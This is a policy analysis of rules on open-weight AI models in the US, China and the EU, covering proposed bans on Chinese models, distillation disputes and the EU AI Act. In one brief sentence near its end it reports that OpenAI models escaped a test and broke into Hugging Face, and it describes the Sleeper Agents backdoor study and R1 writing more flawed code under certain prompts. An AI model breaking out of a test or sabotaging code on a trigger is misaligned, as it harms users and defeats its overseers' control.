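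Officials could avoid the provision by citing a reason other than catastrophic risk. Lutnick's directive concerned foreign access, and a future Secretary could describe a similar directive as a measure against espionage. Private requests are even harder to control. The text covers any federal action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release because of catastrophic risk. That might include pressure like that on OpenAI, but a company that wants the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue.

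Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Like SAFE AI and MONITOR, it leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have displaced state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the July version's targets.

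### What the states require of a publisher

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement among regulators that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. The state laws take this approach. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It counts making a model available for download as deployment, and it requires developers to secure only unreleased weights, so publishing weights does not violate the law. The law also gives the state no power to stop a release.

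New York's RAISE Act requires companies above the same revenue level to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own framework before it published a model, but can do little about what people have done with the weights since.

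Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The same duty applies to open and closed developers, but regulators will learn much less from it about open-weight models, because companies can report only what they know about. A closed developer has records of how people use its model, while a publisher of weights may first learn of an attack from news reports, if investigators identify the model at all.

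The definition of an incident could cause the opposite problem, too many reports. State laws count unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights as an incident only if actual harm follows. The July FRONTIER text leaves out that condition. Read literally, it could require a report whenever somebody strips the safeguards from a published model in breach of its licence. If every stripped copy of a model like gpt-oss needed a separate report, the few important reports would be hard to find.

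## Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

The US government cannot order Moonshot or Z.ai to withhold a model, so American officials have mostly considered limits on which models American companies and agencies may run. The broadest would ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Supporters of such limits have five concerns, and a ban would address some much more than others.

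### What a ban could prevent

The simplest worry is that users' data ends up in China. DeepSeek's app sends what people type to servers there, where the authorities can demand it. Downloaded weights send nothing by themselves, so where the data goes depends on who runs the model. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb says it runs most of its AI on American models and gets the few Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). In 2025, Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but hosted DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud. A ban on services hosted in China would protect this data, and extending it to the weights would add almost no protection.

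Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, because a model may act differently only when a particular trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of neutral tests and 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of R1's political training than deliberate sabotage. A ban would remove the risk for the firms it covered, but a ban limited to sensitive systems would provide most of the protection, because a flaw in a power company's software matters far more than one in a restaurant's chatbot.

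A ban would most directly address the worry about commercial dependence. In their letter to Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor programming tool, two House committee chairmen warned that American software could come to rely on models "shaped by PRC strategic objectives" (MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*). The danger lies mainly in future versions, because released weights cannot be recalled. That makes a dangerous release more worrying, but it also protects customers who have already downloaded the weights. A ban would end the dependence on Chinese models, but many firms would then depend on a few American suppliers.

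A ban would do less to stop Chinese companies from copying capabilities. A company that trains on Claude's answers gets them through Anthropic's service, and stopping Airbnb from using the resulting model would not cut off that access. A ban would reduce the company's reward for copying, but only in the American market.

Banning domestic firms from using Chinese open-weight models would do almost nothing to prevent misuse by third parties. The criminals who attacked South Korean banks would have ignored American procurement rules, and anyone planning a similar attack in the United States would already be breaking the law.

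### Washington's debate, July to December 2026

The idea of penalising Chinese laboratories predated Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on the Entity List. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

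K3's debut on 17 July revived the debate. Within days Axios reported that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which might discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" that some Chinese companies would be added to the list. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that none had been added over distillation by mid-October.

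Listing a laboratory would also not have stopped anyone from downloading its models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of the Axios report, describes listing as a way to "effectively block American access" to the laboratories' technology. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, but it still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face could still use GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach. Treasury sanctions could do more, because they can bar Americans from dealing with a company at all. Large hosts would then be unable to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires of them.

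In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly advised American AI companies on how to protect their models from distillation. The advisory did not restrict the use of Chinese models. That month The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

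Other members of Congress focused on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also cover software built on those models, so an American company that built its product on a free, downloaded model could lose federal customers.

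Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Zhou, it also covers "derivative models", which are models substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 would probably count, although Nvidia is American. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) recorded that, as of mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

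In November the administration was considering a milder step, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. A notice that only named the model would also not tell worried customers what they most need to know, which is who receives their data. An Airbnb guest, for example, would learn that the company used Qwen, but not whether the guest's messages went to an American hosting provider or to Alibaba.

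The one major new rule that took effect concerned chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that from 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there may divert them.

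| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on business use | American companies | Not adopted |
| Entity List entry for Z.ai | Exporters to Z.ai | In force since January 2025 |
| Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Exporters to DeepSeek | On hold since June 2026 |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion in November |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced in October |
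| Section 1651 | Defense Department | Proposed in the Senate |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | Some federal agencies and several states | In force |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate because a laboratory needs it for every new model. But chip controls may also encourage open releases, since a developer that lacks the chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish the weights and let other companies run the model, as Moonshot did with K3.

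### The House committees' report

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report on American companies' use of these models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, had opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. The committees reviewed company documents and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and consulted federal agencies, AI developers and academics. They made five findings:

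- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance explain the demand, and American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms also help supply training data.
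- Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they previously gave away.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security.

The evidence for demand is strong. The companies told the committees why they had chosen these models, and their choice made commercial sense. Reuters reports in *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. But OpenRouter handles a small share of world sales, and three companies cannot represent the whole economy. If much of the use is hard to track, nobody can say with confidence how widespread it is.

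To support their claim about dependence, the chairmen cite a Chinese State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Both are good evidence of intent. The chairmen also cite licences like K3's, which require large commercial users to negotiate.

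The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove than radios, because people adapt and rename models and build them into other products.

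They are right about tracing, but replacing a model is often much easier than replacing a radio. Lindy, the startup that reportedly left Claude for DeepSeek, could presumably switch again. Replacement takes longer when a company has fine-tuned a model and built its product around the model's quirks.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for establishing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers'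 products.

None of the recommendations Smalley lists would ban ordinary commercial use. That fits the chairmen's position in July, when they wrote to DoorDash that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)). The bill of materials seems the most useful proposal, because a rule barring Chinese models from power stations will fail if the operators do not know which models their software contains.

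An American alternative would take longer. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the startup Reflection AI, according to Zhou. In October, Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, but it did not reach the top twelve in Artificial Analysis's end-of-year ranking of large open models.

### The distillation dispute

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed public accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

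American developers do not offer their services in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and spread requests over several providers, using software that switched routes when one was blocked. One aim was to collect the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful than final answers for training a student model.

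The agencies also make the stronger and much less certain claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement. They say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but Fable 5 was available for less than three weeks before K3's debut. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June and restored it around 1 July. Pre-training a model as large as K3 takes weeks or months, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the later stages. Those stages matter greatly for skills such as programming, but they build on abilities that Moonshot had to develop some other way or take from earlier models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer would benefit from the accusation, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

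The quantity of copied data does not settle the question either. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but a small set of well-chosen examples can considerably improve a model that has already been trained.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek published R1 in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later models, but not for R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that allows almost any use.

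There is nevertheless good evidence of large-scale copying. Anthropic in February and the agencies in September described similar methods, and OpenAI had made similar allegations to a House committee in 2025. But outsiders cannot check the account records behind these claims or measure how much the copying improved any particular model.

Distillation is an ordinary technique, as the agencies acknowledge. Developers routinely use their large models to train smaller ones, and anyone may distil an open-weight model if its licence allows it. Buying answers from a closed model to train a competitor is usually a breach of contract, because it breaks the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close the account or sue. It is not obviously theft, because American copyright law protects works by human authors, and a model's answers mostly have no human author.

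Using false identities or proxies to get around a block is more serious because it adds deception to a broken promise. Extracting reasoning that a developer deliberately hides comes closest to taking a trade secret. In these cases the wrong is in how the company obtained the material, so "misappropriation" describes some distillation but not all.

American developers are open to a similar criticism. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* mocked OpenAI for complaining, since OpenAI had itself taken content from across the web without permission. The comparison has some force, because both sides learned from work without its owners' consent. But reading a public web page does not require a fraudulent account, and wrongdoing by OpenAI would not make a Chinese company's conduct lawful.

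The advisory recommends that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm honest customers mistaken for distillers, who would receive worse work without knowing why. If the company refused to answer, those customers would at least know to look elsewhere.

Anthropic has had some success with other defences. In October it restricted users' ability to edit conversation history, isolated newer models' reasoning from older models, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. According to Zhou, the company reported that these measures cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, with false positives below 0.1 percent. It conceded that they cost revenue and could disrupt legitimate users, and warned that distillers would move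 to less protected services unless other companies did the same. David Sacks, the White House adviser, suggested that such defences could make immediate government action less necessary. They also address the copying directly, which a ban on American customers using Chinese models would not do.

### The case against a ban

Brookings argues that a ban would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares Chinese models with Chinese electric cars, which punitive tariffs keep out of the United States. It says the tariffs left American drivers with higher prices, less choice and less innovation, while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate markets elsewhere. A ban on models could likewise leave American businesses paying more while the rest of the world standardises on Chinese technology.

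The comparison with tariffs on Chinese electric cars holds well for prices and choice. It is weaker for foreign markets, because Chinese carmakers had sold few electric cars in the United States before the tariffs, and their growth abroad had mainly other causes. The comparison also leaves out security worries. Brookings says those who raise them offer "little to no supporting evidence", a claim that was easier to defend in August than after the release of GLM-5.3 and the South Korean breaches. But even that later evidence concerns attackers, who would not be stopped by a ban on American firms using the models.

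A further objection is that a ban would take a useful tool away from defenders. Uren says American companies choose these models because they are cheap, run on the company's own hardware and are good at cybersecurity tasks. Hugging Face needed all three qualities in July, when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. An exception for security work could preserve this use, but a company under attack has no time to apply for one.

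Enforcement would also be difficult. The model behind Cursor was reportedly built on one of Moonshot's, and many of Cursor's customers would not have known. Officials would have to decide how heavily a model must draw on Chinese models to count as Chinese, and whether an American model trained partly on K3's outputs qualifies. Developers could easily evade a narrow definition by fine-tuning, while a broad one could cover much American research. The courts might also strike down the ban on free-speech grounds, though Vagle considers it unsettled whether weights are speech.

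These objections are strong against a general ban but much weaker against limits on use by government and critical infrastructure. An agency that refuses to buy a model does not stop anyone else from using it, and a power company can afford to pay more for software it has better reason to trust.

### DeepSeek in other democracies

Other democracies acted against DeepSeek early in 2025, mostly by restricting its app and online service. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection.

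South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including prompts that went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. A regulator can bargain like this with a company that wants to keep its customers, but no such company operates a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

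Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government use within days of the Italian order, and the Czech Republic followed in July. In the United States, some federal agencies and several states have banned it from government devices, according to SecurityWeek. A government can write such a rule to cover the weights too, since the rule applies only to its own staff.

The orders in Italy and South Korea did not restrict DeepSeek's weights. A company in Milan could still download R1, run it on a server in Italy and keep every prompt there. The regulators relied on privacy law, which applies to whoever processes personal data, and DeepSeek processes none when someone else runs its model. These cases are therefore poor precedents for banning weights. A government that wanted a ban would need evidence of hidden flaws or dangerous abilities.

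### Beijing's draft export controls

China may itself limit foreign access to its models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse of AI, including systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation ended on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day of the announcement.

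Under the draft, companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need permission to export restricted ones. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The restricted group includes some AI chip designs and information-processing technologies. An industry researcher described the categories more broadly, telling the newspaper that "core large models" were prohibited and "important large models" restricted. If officials read the categories that broadly, they could block the export of almost any leading model.

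The controls would apply to deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not to letting foreigners use them through a programming interface, website or app. When foreigners use a model this way, the developer keeps the weights, can cut off a customer and earns money from every request. The exclusion would therefore let Chinese companies keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more control over the technology itself. The US government took the opposite approach in June, when it required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

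This division is awkward for foreign governments worried about data. The draft does not restrict the apps that send users' data to Chinese companies, but it could restrict the weights that foreigners can run without sending data to anyone.

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, so K3 and GLM-5.3 would stay available. It is less clear whether future models would be exempt, because weights are not public until a developer publishes them, and officials could treat that first publication as an export. The ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that at least some releases would need a licence. Beijing could then delay a model, refuse permission or demand changes before release, which no democracy can do to a Chinese developer.

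Beijing has had good reasons to allow open releases so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists several: the models advertise Chinese technology, bring customers to Chinese cloud services, help startups attract money and talent, and challenge the high prices of American rivals. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might lead to one.

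GLM-5.3 came out after Webster wrote, and the ministry's concern about malicious software suggests that Beijing now takes this threat more seriously. If Beijing held back models with strong hacking abilities, it would do far more against misuse than an American ban on business use could. It could also use the same licensing power to reserve the best weights for Chinese companies and sell everyone else access to a service. Reuters had reported in July that officials discussed limiting overseas access to models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Businesses abroad could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but they would have to find their next model elsewhere or accept a service that Beijing could cut off.

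## The European Union, the United Kingdom and other democracies

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about open models than any American law. It does not require permission to publish weights, and it exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, except for the most capable models. Since August 2026 it has also let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine companies and order models off the market. The United Kingdom has relied on developers' cooperation to test frontier models. South Korea has a binding law that applies only above a high threshold, while Japan, Canada, India and Australia have mostly used guidance.

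### What open-source developers are excused from

The Act calls the company that puts a model on the EU market its "provider", wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public site counts as putting them on the market, even if the download is free. The provider is the company that developed the model, not the site that hosts the file. The guidelines generally cover models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

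The exemption for open-source models is in *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text. A related exemption applies to foreign companies' duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the two exemptions work together.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
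| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption is narrower than its name suggests. Its main justification is that an open model already provides much of the information the documentation would contain. That reasoning does not extend to copyright, because people can learn little about the training text from the weights.

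Many open-weight models do not qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research, require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or charge for commercial use. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 almost certainly would not qualify either, because large hosting companies must negotiate with Moonshot.

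A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular groups. The developer may also verify people's identities before they download the model. But these checks would do little to contain a dangerous model, because everyone who passes them must be free to share the file.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

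The Act applies its strictest requirements only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. Publishing such a model's weights makes it easier to inspect but does not make it less dangerous, so the reason for exempting open-weight models does not apply to it.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

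The European threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European line and below the American one. But even the lower line misses some important models. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

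6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a third of the threshold.

Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer must count the computing power it uses to generate private training examples, but the European Commission lets it leave out the computing power used to train the teacher model. A student model could therefore learn a good deal from a frontier model and still stay below the 10²⁵ threshold.

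Designation is meant to catch such cases. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, start with the number of weights, the training data and the computing power. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact once it has reached 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits a closed service with customer accounts much better than a file that anyone can copy. Designation also takes time. When the Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the provider's extra duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision, which is too late to affect the release if the model is already public.

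### One company, two models

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model with 100 billion weights, all used for every token, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. The company publishes everything the exemption requires under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

The developer of the open model must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and cooperate with the authorities if they ask. It does not have to notify the Commission, and these rules do not require it to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer of an equally capable closed model would have to write more documentation, but would not have to run those tests either.

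The company should still calculate carefully, because the guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent and the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. They also count anything the company later does to the model as work on the same model. If it uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to improve the model next spring, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵. The company then has to notify the Commission and loses the exemption, although thousands of people may already have the earlier version.

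A customer who fine-tunes the model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original computing power, here 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This threshold exempts almost everyone who adapts a model for ordinary purposes, but also anyone who strips the safeguards for a few hundred dollars. California's SB 1047 also judged alterations by their cost.

If the company plans a larger model, with 150 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens, training will take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the company will know before training begins that it will cross the threshold, and it then has two weeks to notify the Commission. This early notice is one of the Act's best features for open weights, because European officials should hear of a model weeks or months before anyone can download it. The July text of the American FRONTIER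 Act would let a developer file its first report on the day of publication.

The company may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it. By late 2026 this might well be true. The Commission would consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it performs on benchmarks. The company must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards to avoid the classification, but it can count them towards its duty to reduce the risks.

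The open licence makes no difference unless the Commission accepts the argument. The company has to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the dangers it finds. It must also write the documentation that its smaller model was exempt from, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can then publish the weights without anyone's approval.

The duty to reduce risks lasts throughout a model's life, but the Lyon company cannot change copies that other people hold, so it has to do most of this work before publication and allow for what others may do to the model. The European Commission holds a new provider responsible for large modifications, partly because the original developer could not foresee the change in risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of small modifications, such as cheap fine-tuning that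 removes refusals.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A developer must write down in advance what level of risk it will accept, assess the model against that level, and hold the model back if the risk is too high. By the time of release, it must give a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It should usually involve outside evaluators too.

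The Code requires a developer's safeguards to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer will release the model. If the weights will soon be public, refusals that an hour of fine-tuning can remove would therefore count for little. The Code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, which can include not publishing the weights at first. It also requires developers to protect the weights strongly against theft until they publish them, unless the model is weaker than one that anyone can already download.

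The waiver rests on the same reasoning as the American export rule of January 2025. The provision on fine-tuning matters more, because it comes close to requiring a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The weak point is that each developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk. Two companies could get the same results from the same tests, reach opposite decisions, and both say they had followed the Code.

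A company that declines to sign the Code must still obey the Act. The European Commission expects the company to explain how its own measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and access. Signatories get simpler supervision, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

### The power to stop a release

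The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, request that a provider reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a startup that gives its models away and has little revenue could still be fined up to €15 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how officials will use these powers. When they evaluate a closed model, they can ask for its weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's staff. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. In an emergency, the Commission can issue an interim order to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

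An interim order requires both an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The second requirement may not matter much for a model with systemic risk, because a developer about to publish a dangerous model has probably failed in its duty to reduce the risk. A smaller open-source model is harder to stop because its developer may have done everything the law asks. The Commission would probably have to designate the model as having systemic risk first, and then find a breach of the duties that come with designation.

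Like an American shutdown order, a recall could make the Lyon company take down its download page but could not retrieve the copies.

The Act also applies to Chinese developers. Z.ai became a provider when it made GLM-5.3 available to Europeans, and the Commission could in theory have tried to block the release during the two weeks when Z.ai was holding back the weights. Such an order would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. The Commission's best leverage is access to European customers, which matters less to a company that gives its weights away than to one that sells a service.

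European businesses may feel the effects more than the developer does. Under the guidelines, if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway becomes the provider. A small software firm could then be responsible for the risks of a frontier model that it did not train and knows little about. Most firms would avoid such a model, so the rule would partly restrict use.

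### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were released three days after the cutoff.

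The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement, along with a secure channel for whistleblowers and another through which companies that build on general-purpose models can report a provider. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so it saw the office's change in tone first-hand, but it also has an interest in persuading them that they need help.

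A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's powers, and some politicians think enforcement has been too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted after a summer of hacking incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The newsletter also cites a New York Times finding that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

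Forty people might be enough to supervise a few closed developers that want to keep their European customers. Supervising open-weight models is a larger job because the office would need to watch for capable models below the threshold, from companies that have not contacted it, and decide within days whether to designate one.

The law also has a gap for closed models. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

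### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give businesses more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the open-source exemption or the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

One of two smaller amendments that affect people who publish weights removed the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU by approving it. The Code therefore stays voluntary, and officials cannot make it binding on companies that refused to sign, such as Meta.

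The other amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable workarounds that don't need "significant technical modification". An image generator that produces these pictures after a slightly reworded request would fail this test. A developer may have a defence if someone removes the safeguards by retraining the model, although the EU's lawmakers did not say how much retraining counts as significant. If people misuse a system, the corrections its provider must make depend partly on how the provider released it. The regulation gives open-source release as an example, evidently because lawmakers recognised that nobody can repair a downloaded copy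 remotely.
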